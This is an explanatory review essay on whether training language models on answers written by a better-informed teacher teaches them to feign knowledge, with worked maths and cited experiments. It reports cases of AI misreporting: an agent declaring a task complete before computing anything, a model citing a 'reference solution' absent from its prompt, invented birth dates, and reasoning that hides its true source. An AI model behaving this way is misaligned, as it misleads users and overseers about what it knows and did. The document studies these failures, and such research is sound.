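# Does training on hint-conditioned outputs teach models to feign knowledge they lack?

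## What hint-conditioned training is and what would count as feigned knowledge

Hint-conditioned training means training a language model on responses whose author could see something that the model will not see in use. The author may be a person, a stronger model, or the same model with a longer prompt. The extra material may be a reference answer, a retrieved document or a page of instructions. Developers train this way because better-informed authors write better responses. It is an open question whether the benefit lasts once the extra material is gone, and *MASS* (2026), a paper on one such method, treats this as the central difficulty of the approach. One worry is that the model learns to write like an informed author without having the author's information.

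Suppose someone asks a teacher when a woman was born, and the teacher checks her personal record and answers "1962". A developer then trains a model on the question and answer without the record. Nothing else in the model's training data mentions the woman, so the model must learn to produce "1962" from the question alone.

A *hint* is any context that the writer of a training response had but the trained model lacks at test time. Much of the literature calls this "privileged information." The *informed teacher* is the person or model that writes or scores responses while seeing the hint. The *student* is the model being trained, which sees only the question.

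### How the answer gets into the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters over a very large body of text so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same objective on a smaller collection of questions paired with the answers a developer wants. At each position the model receives the true preceding text instead of its own output, which is called *teacher forcing*. In use, the model continues from its own output, and it can drift once that output stops resembling its training text. Robert and Qader (2026) call this problem by its usual name, exposure bias, in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation methods.

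The training objective doesn't record how the teacher got the answer. Training raises the probability of "1962" by the same rule whether the teacher read the year, remembered it or guessed.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, often including the probabilities the teacher gave every possible next token and not only the token it chose. In the classical version, the teacher and student are different models given the same input. In *context distillation*, as Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) explain in *Learning by Distilling Context*, they start with identical parameters, and the student learns from the teacher because the teacher's prompt includes detailed instructions and worked examples, while its own has little more than the task. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student writes a response, the same model scores each token with a hint in its prompt, and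 training moves the student toward those scores. Robert and Qader illustrate the teacher's prompt with the question "What is 3 × 4?", the answer "12", and an instruction to read the solution and then produce one's own reasoning.

### Where hints come from

Hints enter real training by several routes, some of them deliberate.

- System prompts that developers remove afterwards. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation with a prompt of fourteen conversations featuring a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On many tests the distilled model did about as well as a model that still had the prompt. For its o-series reasoning models, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes inserting safety rules into the system prompt, generating responses that reason about them, and deleting the prompt before fine-tuning. Mitra, Del Corro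 and colleagues (2023), in *Orca 2*, call their version "prompt erasing": a strong model gets detailed instructions on how to approach a type of task, and the smaller student sees only a generic instruction to be careful and helpful. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, distil optimised system prompts, and also lessons that a model extracted from its own past solutions.
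- Reference solutions. In on-policy self-distillation for mathematics, the scoring copy of the model usually sees a verified solution. For agents, which work through a task over many turns by calling software, the hint can be a short instruction written for that one task.
- Retrieved documents. A model with a search tool writes the training responses, and the student learns to write them without the search results.
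- Annotators' own knowledge, or whatever they looked up. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, warn that human-written answers in ordinary instruction datasets may contain facts that are new to the model.
- A stronger model's larger store of facts. This is the borderline case, because the teacher has extra knowledge and no extra context. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, considers developers who train open models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. The two models probably know different facts, so the copy learns to assert things it has no basis for. It may also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

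### What the student may learn

A student trained on the pair about the birth year may learn the content of the hint, that this woman was born in 1962. It may instead learn to express doubt, and answer a similar question with "I don't know" or "probably the 1960s". Or it may learn to sound informed, and give an equally exact birth year for someone it knows nothing about.

The teacher had the record, so the training answer expresses no doubt, and any habit of admitting ignorance has to come from other training. A student can also be uncertain in its probabilities without expressing doubt in its text. If its probability is spread over fifty possible years, each sampled answer still states a single year without qualification.

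Goldberg, following a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, separates this into two cases. If the model already knows the answer, fine-tuning strengthens an existing link. If it does not, the model either memorises the pair, which is harmless but helps with nothing else, or generalises and learns to make answers up. One reader commented on the post that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might simply add the fact, much as pretraining does. That may be right about the woman in the training set, but it does not help with another person whose record the student has never seen in any form.

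An agent can keep the form of a correct solution without its content. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs on the same task. With an instruction in its prompt, the model takes two turns to fetch a list of recommended songs, count the artists and submit the most frequent one. After self-distillation, and without the instruction, the model still takes two turns and ends with a confident call. But it queries playlists instead of recommendations, declares the task complete before computing anything, and submits a variable that it never assigned a value.

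### Three ways to sound informed

Output shows *feigned knowledge* when it implies knowledge or evidence the model does not have. The plainest form is the *unsupported specific*, which is a date, name or figure stated as fact without basis in the input or in what the model reliably knows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrasts an overconfident "September 30" with the less specific "Sometime in autumn".

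They trace such guesses to pretraining, which fits a model to facts too arbitrary to infer, and to tests that give no credit for "I don't know". By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can therefore invent birth years without having trained on an informed teacher's answers, so invented birth years alone don't show that such training caused them.

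Reasoning can look like a derivation without being one. Suppose the student writes, "She started school in 1968, children there start at six, so she was born in 1962." The arithmetic is correct, but the question contained no school date. A teacher with the record can easily write such lines by working backwards from the birth year. A student that copies this style can produce similar steps without knowing the year they were meant to reach. Researchers often track the tone of such reasoning through *deliberation words* such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", which some papers call epistemic markers. Their absence alone proves little, since a model has no reason to hesitate over an easy sum.

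The most literal form is *claimed access*, a statement implying that the model has seen a source it was never given. In the running example, this would be "Her record gives 1962." *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes a real case from a model trained toward the scores of a copy of itself that had access to solutions. The model's prompt contained a problem about a sample of prices but no reference solution. The model still assumed there were nine prices, on the grounds that "the reference solution" used nine values. It then noted that "the reference solution says" no, which contradicted its own calculation.

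A model can mention an absent document and still know what it says. OpenAI's published sample of reasoning from its o1 model includes the line "Let's check the policy", followed by a fair application of the rules on helping people evade the police. The model had learned the substance of the policy in training. The wording alone cannot distinguish this case from the one about the prices, so one also has to check whether the model knows the content.

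### Which hints a student can do without

Hints differ in how many training examples they cover. A *shared context*, like the fourteen conversations, is the same for every example. A *per-example hint*, like the woman's record or the solution to one problem, changes from question to question. A student can learn what a shared context contains because thousands of examples depend on the same text, whereas each birth record is relevant to only one answer. OpenAI's safety rules fall in between because the developers matched the text to the category of each request, but a model can usually tell the category from the request itself.

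A *recoverable hint* is one whose relevant content the student can work out from the question and what it already knows. Whether a hint is recoverable depends on the student as much as on the hint. Almost any current model can recover Marie Curie's birth year, but not the year in the record. A reference solution is recoverable only for a model that can solve the problem.

Researchers in robotics and control drew this distinction before language-model researchers did. Robert and Qader describe a driving system in which one agent saw the exact layout of the road scene and a second, with only a camera, imitated it. The imitation worked because the image showed what the first agent knew. Imitation yields provably poor behaviour when the teacher acts on something that the student's sensors never reveal. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a financial example in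 which an expert trades on a non-public source and always profits. A model that imitates the trades without the source is as likely to lose as to profit, but still predicts a profit after every trade because every trade in its training data made one. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses such "delusions" in general and notes that they become negligible when the observations reveal enough about what the expert knew.

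Robert and Qader conclude from this history that a hint helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. For language models, nearly all the studies supporting this rule are preprints less than six months old, on models of at most a few billion parameters.

### Neither lying nor concealment

Feigning in this sense is a property of the text, whereas lying also depends on what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) adopts the standard definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or believes to be false. To test for belief, the benchmark asks a model about a proposition in neutral wording, repeats the question three times and adds two questions about related details. If the answers do not agree, it treats the model as having no belief and does not count a lie. A student that names a different year each time someone asks about the stranger would therefore not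 be counted as lying, even though its answer implies knowledge it lacks. Whether the model in any sense registers the lack is a separate question for research on *calibration*, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

A model can also commit the reverse fault, hiding a source it has rather than implying one it lacks. For example, it may copy the year from the record in its prompt, then present the school-date derivation as the way it got the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a growing literature showing that written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced an answer. This fault can lead to feigned knowledge in another model. A teacher model that reads the solution and then writes "its own reasoning" may hide its use of the solution, and a student trained on that output learns the derivation without having the solution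 behind it.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

To test whether the hint is responsible, an experimenter would have one author answer the same questions with and without the hint. Two copies of the same student would each train on one set of answers, then face new questions without hints, including many whose hints they could not recover. The two sets should match in size, length and share of correct answers. Matching the share of correct answers is difficult because an author without the hint gets more of the hard questions wrong, so dropping wrong answers from that set alone would leave it with easier questions. The experimenter would also test the original model, because models readily invent birthdays even without this training. Robert and Qader recommend a further control with an empty or random hint, which would show whether the hint's content matters.

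Besides accuracy, the experimenter needs to count unsupported specifics, admissions of doubt, invalid steps and references to absent sources in the output of the student working without the hint. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) shows why the hint must be absent. Its search for words such as "hint" and "secret" found more and more leaks in the traces produced during training, but no meaningful rise when the student worked without the hint.

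Familiar evidence often doesn't meet this standard. Another reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained only with supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than models also trained with reinforcement learning. That comparison changes the training method but not the information available to the answer writers, so it cannot isolate the effect of a hint.

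Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, come much closer. They fine-tuned one model on 800 correct mathematical responses written without access to the solution, and separately on 800 correct responses written with it. Training on the second set lowered the model's test scores much more. But responses in that set averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 in the first, so the model also had far less written reasoning to learn from. Seeing the solution may itself lead to shorter responses, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from the hint's other effects.

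For facts, the closest work is the pilot study by Lin and colleagues. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents, then trained one copy of the model on each set. By an automatic fact-checking score, 55.4% of the original model's statements were correct with retrieval and 39.1% without. After training, the copy trained on the retrieval-based biographies scored lower, at 35.7%, than the copy trained on those written from memory, at 37.9%. Per biography, the first copy made 13.5 correct statements and 23.7 false ones, and the second made 13.4 and 21.8. Training on the retrieval-based biographies therefore led to about two more false statements per biography and almost the same number of correct ones. The gap is small, and because the score does not measure hedging, it cannot show whether the first copy became more assertive or only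 less accurate.

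## What a student converges to when its teacher knows more

With enough data and training, a student that cannot see the hint can at best match the average of what its informed teacher would write across all the hints that could have come with the question. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved this for simulated agents that learn to act by copying an expert. Three papers from 2026 derive the same result for self-distillation. A student can therefore learn to state facts it does not know, even when every training answer was true.

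### Why the student learns an average

At a given position in a response, let X be the question and the text so far, R the hint, and Y the next token. The teacher receives both X and R, and gives Y the probability T(Y|R). The student receives only X, and gives Y the probability S(Y). Many questions look alike to the student but come with different hints. The averaged teacher, A(Y), is the average of T(Y|R) over those hints, weighted by how often each hint occurs.

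Training moves S toward T. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The loss is

L = E[ log₂ ( T(Y|R) / S(Y) ) ]

where E is the average over hints, and over the tokens the teacher would write given each hint. Multiplying and dividing by A(Y) inside the logarithm splits the loss into two parts:

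L = E[ log₂ ( A(Y) / S(Y) ) ] + E[ log₂ ( T(Y|R) / A(Y) ) ]

The part with S in it is the student's divergence from the averaged teacher, and it falls to zero when S equals A. The other part does not contain S, so no change to the student can reduce it. It is the conditional mutual information, I(Y;R|X), which is the number of bits the hint gives about the teacher's next token beyond what the question and the text so far already give. Yang and colleagues state this split of the loss as their Theorem 1.

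Ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written answers has the same optimum, because its loss differs from L only by the unpredictability of the teacher's wording once the hint is known, which the student cannot change either. A small model may be unable to represent the average exactly. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) shows that the training target stays the same in that case, and the model gets as close to the average as it can.

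### The birth year in numbers

Suppose that from the way someone asks about the woman, the student can narrow her birth year to four possibilities. Among the women it cannot tell apart from her, 40% were born in 1962, 30% in 1961, 20% in 1963 and 10% in 1960. The teacher reads each woman's record and states her year without qualification. Averaged over these women, the teacher names the four years in those proportions, and so does the best possible student.

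If that student samples its answer, it is right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. If it always picks the most likely year, it is right 40% of the time. Its loss cannot fall below 1.85 bits, the entropy, or unpredictability, of the four years. The table compares this student with three others that sample their answers.

| Student | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
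| Matches the averaged teacher | 30% | 70% | 0% | 1.85 |
| Gives the four years equal weight | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Gives 1962 a weight of 97% and the others 1% each | 39% | 61% | 0% | 4.00 |
| Says "I don't know" a fifth of the time, otherwise matches the average | 24% | 56% | 20% | 2.17 |

The student that sometimes admits ignorance makes the fewest false statements, but its loss is 0.32 bits above the minimum. No training answer contained "I don't know", so any probability it gives to those words reduces the probability it gives to the years. Further training on the same answers would stop it from admitting ignorance.

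The best student's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so when it gives a year 40%, that year is right 40% of the time. These probabilities are less certain than the teacher's. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the general version of this result, that the averaged teacher's entropy is at least as high as the informed teacher's average entropy. But the student's prose sounds just as certain as the teacher's. It doesn't say "probably 1962" or "the early 1960s", because the teacher's answers, written with the year already given, didn't need such hedges.

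A teacher that sometimes admits ignorance does not solve the problem. Suppose a fifth of the records lack a birth year, and the teacher writes "I don't know" for those women. If nothing in the question shows whose record is blank, the student in the last row of the table becomes the best one. It declines to answer a fifth of the time, at random, whether or not the woman's record is complete. It has learned how often birth years are missing from the records, which is unrelated to which birth years it knows.

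The direction of the divergence matters more than these papers suggest. L averages over the tokens the teacher would write, but some on-policy methods average over the student's tokens instead, and Yang and colleagues also describe this variant. Under this reversed loss, the best student follows a geometric average of the teacher's probabilities, which nearly excludes any answer that some plausible hint rules out. Suppose the teacher gives the recorded year 98.9%, "I don't know" 1%, and the three other years 0.1% between them. The best student says "I don't know" 1% of the time under the usual loss and about 41% of the time under the reversed loss. Stating a year every time therefore results from the usual loss combined with a confident teacher, not from missing information alone.

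### When the student can recover the hint

Now suppose the question mentions that the woman turned eighteen in June 1980. Only the record with 1962 fits. The averaged teacher is identical to the teacher, I(Y;R|X) is zero, and the student can reach zero loss by working out the year. It will state "1962" as flatly as before, but now the question justifies that answer. The training answers are word for word the same in both cases.

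The theorem accounts for information but not computation. A well-posed mathematics problem determines its own answer, so a reference answer adds no information by this measure, even for a student that could never solve the problem. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the fact that a problem usually has several valid solutions and the student's input doesn't show which one the teacher was given. A realistic measure of the gap would also have to include what a particular student can't work out.

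Hossain and colleagues cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts at mathematics problems partway, then had the model continue from the same point with and without the reference solution in its prompt. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. A solution to a different problem did not help. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the gap on failed attempts was smaller, at 67% against 50%. The solution helped mostly where the model had failed without it, and about 70% of the training signal in standard self-distillation fell on attempts that never reached a correct answer.

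Their measurements also complicate one piece of evidence for the theorem. Yang and colleagues observed that the divergence between student and informed teacher fell briefly and then leveled off, but kept falling when the teacher was a stronger model that saw only the question. They interpret the plateau as the irreducible term. But Hossain and colleagues attribute 55% of the initial divergence in their smaller model to differences in prompt formatting and only 30% to what the reference solution contained. Yang and colleagues also copied the student's weights into the teacher every ten steps, so the student's target kept changing. The theorem does predict a plateau, but the plateau's height doesn't measure the hidden information.

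### A guess that becomes evidence

The averaging result describes one token at a time, but a response has many, and the student predicts each one from the text before it, including the response's earlier tokens. *Shaking the foundations* uses a small game to show what can go wrong.

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from many recorded games, which show the box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew before choosing. The model correctly learns that the expert picks each box half the time and that the chosen box always holds the prize.

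Then the model plays. It picks box 1 at random, in keeping with what it learned. To predict what is inside, it treats "box 1" the way it treated the expert's choices, as a sign of where the prize is. The prediction is a prize, with certainty, and it would have been the same for box 2. The true chance is one half. *Shaking the foundations* calls this self-delusion and traces it to the difference between two probabilities:

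P(prize | box 1 chosen) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1 chosen)) = 1/2

The *do* marks an intervention, a choice that came from outside the process that generated the data. The expert's choice reveals where the prize was because it depended on the location, but the model's own choice didn't depend on the location and so gives no information about it.

A student that builds on a birth year it has just sampled is in the same position. Suppose the teacher's answers mention the year and then the year the woman started school, six years later. The student writes "She was born in 1961" 30% of the time. In the training data, those words appeared only when the record listed 1961, and 1967 always followed. After writing them, the student therefore gives "1967" a probability close to 100%, although the chance that she started school that year is still 30%. Its probabilities are calibrated for the birth year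 but badly overconfident for the school year, because it predicts the school year as if the birth year were established. It could add a graduation date and her age at some historical event, and every detail would agree with the others. This differs from exposure bias because the text still looks just like the training text.

*Shaking the foundations* simulates how persistent the error can be. A model that doesn't know which of five levers is best imitates an expert who usually pulls the best one. In one run, the model pulled lever 3 on 19 of 20 turns and collected five rewards. It never tried lever 1, the best one, because it counted each of its own pulls of lever 3 as further evidence that an expert favoured that lever. When the simulation treated the model's past pulls as interventions, the model explored and found lever 1.

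### Teacher-written text and teacher scores

The school-date error comes from learning on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the text and the informed teacher scores it. Suppose the student has written "She was born in 1961. She started school in", and the teacher gives probabilities for the next token. The student chose 1961 without seeing the record, so its choice carries no information about the record, and all four years keep their original odds. If the teacher answers from the record, the target for the school year, averaged over the possible records, is 1968 at 40%, 1967 at 30%, 1969 at 20% and 1966 at 10%. The student therefore learns to stay uncertain about the school date whatever birth year it has just named.

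*Shaking the foundations* calls this arrangement counterfactual teaching and proves that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way converges to the intervention probabilities. Recorded demonstrations, however many, cannot in general teach a model these probabilities, because they never show what the expert would have done after the learner's own choices. This advantage of on-policy training is separate from the usual argument about drift.

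The advantage depends on how the teacher continues after a false sentence. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, and a teacher that does so will favour 1967 after 1961 whatever the record says, which restores the delusion. A teacher may instead correct the sentence, for example with "No, she was born in 1962." If it corrects every wrong year, the averaged target contains a correction 60% of the time after "1962" and 90% of the time after "1960". The student would then learn to contradict itself at the right rates, which is a kind of expressed doubt, but its wording would imply that it had just checked the record. In either case it would still name a year first, because the averaging result also applies to teacher scores.

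On-policy scoring can also lose something that teacher-written text would have passed on. Feng and colleagues prove this with a task in which a student must write a string of zeros and ones, and passes if all the digits are the same. The student starts by choosing each digit at random, so with ten digits it passes once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given the student's complete attempt as a hint and writes that attempt's final digit at every position, so its own strings always pass.

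The teacher now scores the student's attempts. At each position it puts all its probability on the student's final digit, which is equally likely to be a zero or a one given the digits so far. Averaged over attempts, the target is half zero and half one, which matches what the student already does. So exact training changes nothing, even though the teacher is perfect and the hint supplies a full bit of information at every position. As the strings get longer, the student's chance of passing approaches zero while the teacher's stays at 100%.

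If the student had trained on strings the teacher wrote, it would have seen only unbroken runs. It would have learned to choose the first digit at random and repeat it, and would have passed every time. Treating its first choice as settled is harmless here, because any choice is correct if the student sticks to it. The same is true of choosing a variable name or one of two valid proof strategies. But a student that guesses a birth year and treats it as settled can be wrong, because its choice does not affect the real year.

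The digit task is a worst case, and Feng and colleagues also prove a condition under which an informed teacher helps. Each change in a token's probability from the student to the averaged teacher is multiplied by the student's chance of success after writing that token. If the sum of these products over the positions the student visits is positive, a small enough step toward the averaged teacher improves the student. Averaging tends to cancel preferences that depend on the particular hint and keep those that hold across hints, such as defining the unknowns before calculating. Standard self-distillation did help in their experiments, raising a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics competitions from 38.6% to 42.8%.

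### What an informed expert never demonstrates

Averaging is most harmful when the best action for an uninformed agent is one an informed agent would never take. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap* and illustrate it with a row of doors. Opening door 1 requires a long, fixed code and earns 1 point. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen anew each round, earns 2 points, and each of the rest loses 2. An expert who knows which door earns 2 points always opens it and never tries door 1. An imitator that doesn't know learns to open one of the unlocked doors at random. With four doors in total, it loses two thirds of a point per round on average, while an agent that had learned the code would gain 1 point every round.

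*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which the agent can find out what the expert knows for a small penalty. One door hides gold worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen before it chooses. If its hearing is reliable, an agent that listens ends up with about 9 points. The expert already knows where the tiger is and never listens, so its demonstrations contain no listening. An imitator that picks a door at random loses 45 points on average.

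For a language model, the counterparts of listening are saying "I don't know", asking a question and looking something up. A teacher that has the record does none of these, so the student's training data contains no examples of them. Filtering for accuracy can remove ordinary errors from training data, but it removes nothing here because every demonstration is the best possible response given what the teacher knows.

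Weihs and colleagues argue that imitating first makes matters worse in the door game, even though later reinforcement learning might repair the habit by rewarding results instead of resemblance to the teacher. The agent must unlearn choosing the free doors and then find the code by chance. In their experiment with four doors and a ten-digit code, imitation alone scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone 0, and combinations of the two −0.17. Their own method, which scored the maximum of 1, imitates the teacher only in situations where a second copy of the student can reproduce the teacher's choice from what the student sees, and relies on rewards everywhere else.

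Whether this carries over to language models depends on the rewards and on what the student still occasionally says. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, then naming 1962 has an expected value of −0.2 and declining is better. If wrong answers also score 0, the expected value rises to 0.4 and reinforcement learning will strengthen the guess. Even a well-designed reward can only strengthen responses that the student produces. An ideal student trained on informed answers would give "I don't know" zero probability. Real models keep some probability on it from their earlier training, so they are more likely to say it than an agent is to find a ten-digit code by chance.

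### Is noise to blame?

An ideal student learns only the average of the hints. That doesn't explain why real students trained in this way sometimes cite reference solutions they have not seen, so Yang and colleagues add a further argument. They point out that the average training signal is identical to the one the averaged teacher would give, which they call harmless, and they attribute this leakage to the individual examples. Each example pulls the student toward its own hint, and although these pulls cancel on average, they do not shrink as training goes on. Early in training, the useful signal shared across examples is larger. Once the student is near the average, the individual pulls dominate, and over many steps they supposedly push the model into storing links between questions and hints. *DemoPSD* (2026) repeats this account as an established explanation of the leakage.

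The decomposition is sound, but the last step does not follow from it. Pulls that cancel on average make a model wander around its optimum, and nothing in the mathematics makes them add up in the direction of the hints. Yang and colleagues reply that changes which happen to store a link lower the loss later, so training keeps them. That is true only if the same question returns with the same hint, and then the pulls for that question no longer cancel, which explains the learning without any need for noise. A real training set has one birth record per woman and usually one reference solution per problem, so every pass through the data pulls in the same direction. The loss on such a set is lowest for a student that has memorised every pair, so the "irreducible" term is irreducible only for questions whose hints the student has not seen.

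Averaging over hints can also preserve wording that claims access to the hint. Suppose the teacher begins 70% of its answers with "Her record gives", whatever the year. That phrase does not vary with the content of the hint, so it contributes nothing to I(Y;R|X) and averaging leaves it intact. The ideal student also begins 70% of its answers with "Her record gives", and then samples a year. The optimum therefore includes the claim of access, and a student would approach it even with infinite data and no noise. Yang and colleagues come close to this point in an appendix, where they note that the student must copy a teacher's tendency to use phrases such as "according to the hint".

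Three details of their mathematics are also weaker than they look. Their formula for the size of the individual pulls omits terms linking different tokens, and the appendix calls the result a lower bound, which it may not be because the omitted terms can be negative. The theorem treats I(Y;R|X) as fixed, which holds only if the teacher is frozen. Their argument that the hint's influence on a shared-weight teacher keeps growing is plausible but not proven. Their experiments cannot settle the cause either, because leakage rose in all three versions of the training they tried, and noise, memorisation and copied phrasing would each produce that result. A better test would use every question only once, which prevents memorisation of repeated pairs, and would remove all mention of the hint from the teacher's preferred wording. If the student still began to cite sources, the noise explanation would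 gain support.

### Memorisation and mixed data

Real students retain traces of individual hints. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, medical questions and code, using a teacher that saw reference answers hidden from the students. They then tested whether an outsider who already had a question and its reference answer could tell if that pair had been in the training set. Their method scored 0.875 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This does not show that the students could recite the pairs. Robert and Qader expect the risk of memorisation to grow the more a hint presupposes the solution.

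Memorising one woman's record does not help a model answer questions about someone else. A low training loss can hide this, because the training questions are the ones that memorisation helps with.

Training data also mix informed answers with other kinds of text. This makes no difference to an ideal student as long as it can tell the kinds apart. Ten thousand "I don't know" replies to questions about share prices would not change its answers about birth years. But real networks use the same parameters for both and generalise from one to the other, so they could start declining questions about birth years or giving exact answers about share prices. We cannot predict which from the averaging result, because it determines the best answer to each question separately and does not cover how a network generalises to questions it has not seen.

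## Context distillation: cases where the missing context is absorbed

A student has to average over hints only if the hints differ. If a developer puts the same system prompt before every question, the averaged teacher is identical to the teacher, and I(Y;R|X), the part of the loss that no training can remove, is zero. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) makes this point about any context that stays fixed throughout a task. In principle, a student could then match its teacher exactly. In experiments, students often recover most of the benefit of a shared context and sometimes do better than the teacher. This is the strongest evidence against the view that hint-conditioned training always teaches models to feign.

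### The procedure

Context distillation as Snell and colleagues practise it has four steps.

1. The developer collects inputs for the task, such as addition problems. They need no correct answers, and a language model can write them.
2. The teacher receives each input in a long prompt that includes the context, and writes a response.
3. The developer cuts any part of the response that the student should do without, such as the intermediate steps.
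4. The student receives the same input in a short prompt, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's for the text that remains.

The teacher's parameters stay fixed throughout. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) compares the loss with that of the on-policy version. The two losses differ only in which model wrote the text.

### A prompt made of conversations

Context distillation aims to reproduce the effect of having text in the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* trained a model to predict ordinary text as the original model would if fourteen conversations, about 4,600 words in total, came first. Fine-tuning on the conversations themselves would have been simpler, but it has a different effect. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common but does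 not predict that its next text will begin with 64.

Distillation passed on behaviour that the conversations didn't directly show. None of them included a refusal of a harmful request, yet prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and distilled models produced about as little toxic text as prompted ones. Crowdworkers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse.

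The conversations in the prompt showed an accurate assistant, but a model can learn to sound like one without being accurate. Askell and colleagues worried about "an honest-seeming facade", such as a model implying that it could book a flight. Of the three qualities they tested (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), their models scored best on honesty, but still made up information when people questioned them freely. The honesty test did not account for what each model knew. Removing the prompt doesn't explain the made-up information, because a model that still has the prompt can make things up in the same way. The prompt itself described an assistant better informed than the model was.

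### Instructions and worked examples

Snell and colleagues tested more specific contexts. For instructions, they used TK-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model, on ten language tasks. The teacher saw a description of each task with good and bad examples, and the student saw only the input. For worked examples, they used a programming model to turn English questions into database queries. The table compares their results with two from Ye and colleagues, who use the on-policy version. The first row shows overlap with reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100, and the others show the percentage of correct answers or games won.

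| Context and task | Source | Before training, no context | With context | After distillation, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for ten language tasks | Snell and colleagues | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 |
| Four worked database queries | Snell and colleagues | 0.3 | 27.7 | 22.1 |
| Eight worked database queries | Snell and colleagues | 0.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| System prompt for medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | Ye and colleagues | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
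| Notes on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3 4B | Ye and colleagues | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 |

The student recovered about three quarters of the benefit of the instructions and nearly all the benefit of eight worked queries. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same eight queries reached only 18.9%. Across the ten language tasks, added explanations that helped the teacher more also tended to help the student more when distilled (a correlation of 0.75).

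A student that learns several contexts also has to know which one applies. Snell and colleagues trained a student to link four tasks to index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each task came with its own kind of text, the student scored 68% with the right number and still scored 61% with the wrong one, because it had learned to recognise the task from the text and mostly ignored the number. When every number appeared with all four kinds of text, it scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

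### Addition without the working

The addition experiment removes the teacher's reasoning as well as its instructions. The model T5-small first learned to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out each step, and got 93% right. The student then trained on the same kind of problem but saw only the question and the final sum. Its accuracy without written steps rose from 0% to 94.7% on 10,000 sums it had not seen.

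This student must have learned to carry out the addition internally. The sum of two eight-digit numbers has more than 100 million possible values, so a student that had learned only what an answer looks like would get almost none right, and memorised sums would not help with new ones. The test sums were the same lengths as the training sums, though, so the result doesn't show whether the student could add longer numbers.

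The same method worked much less well on TK-Instruct, although that model is far larger than T5-small. The teacher got 97% right with written steps, but the student's accuracy without them rose only from 1% to 17%. On simple word problems, such as adding one person's turkeys to another's, it rose from 17% to 30%. One likely reason for the difference between the models is that T5-small practised only addition, while TK-Instruct went through 10,000 sums three times, mixed with more than 65,000 examples of other tasks.

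TK-Instruct therefore still got 83% of the direct sums wrong. Snell and colleagues do not describe the wrong answers, but every training answer was an exact number, so the student's wrong answers were probably exact numbers too. If so, it had learned to sound as certain as the teacher faster than it had learned to add. Both students saw questions that fully determined the answer, but they differed in how much of the calculation they had learned to do without writing it down.

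### Newer methods, and what happens when the context returns

Ye and colleagues distil notes that contain general lessons, such as the rule that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. Such lessons suit distillation because they apply to problems the model has not seen. The extracted lessons raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 75.1% to 77.4%, while giving it its raw earlier solutions instead lowered accuracy to 70.5%. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a separate case, reference solutions for single problems. Even there, showing the teacher a general hint instead of the full solution gave slightly better results at two of three model sizes.

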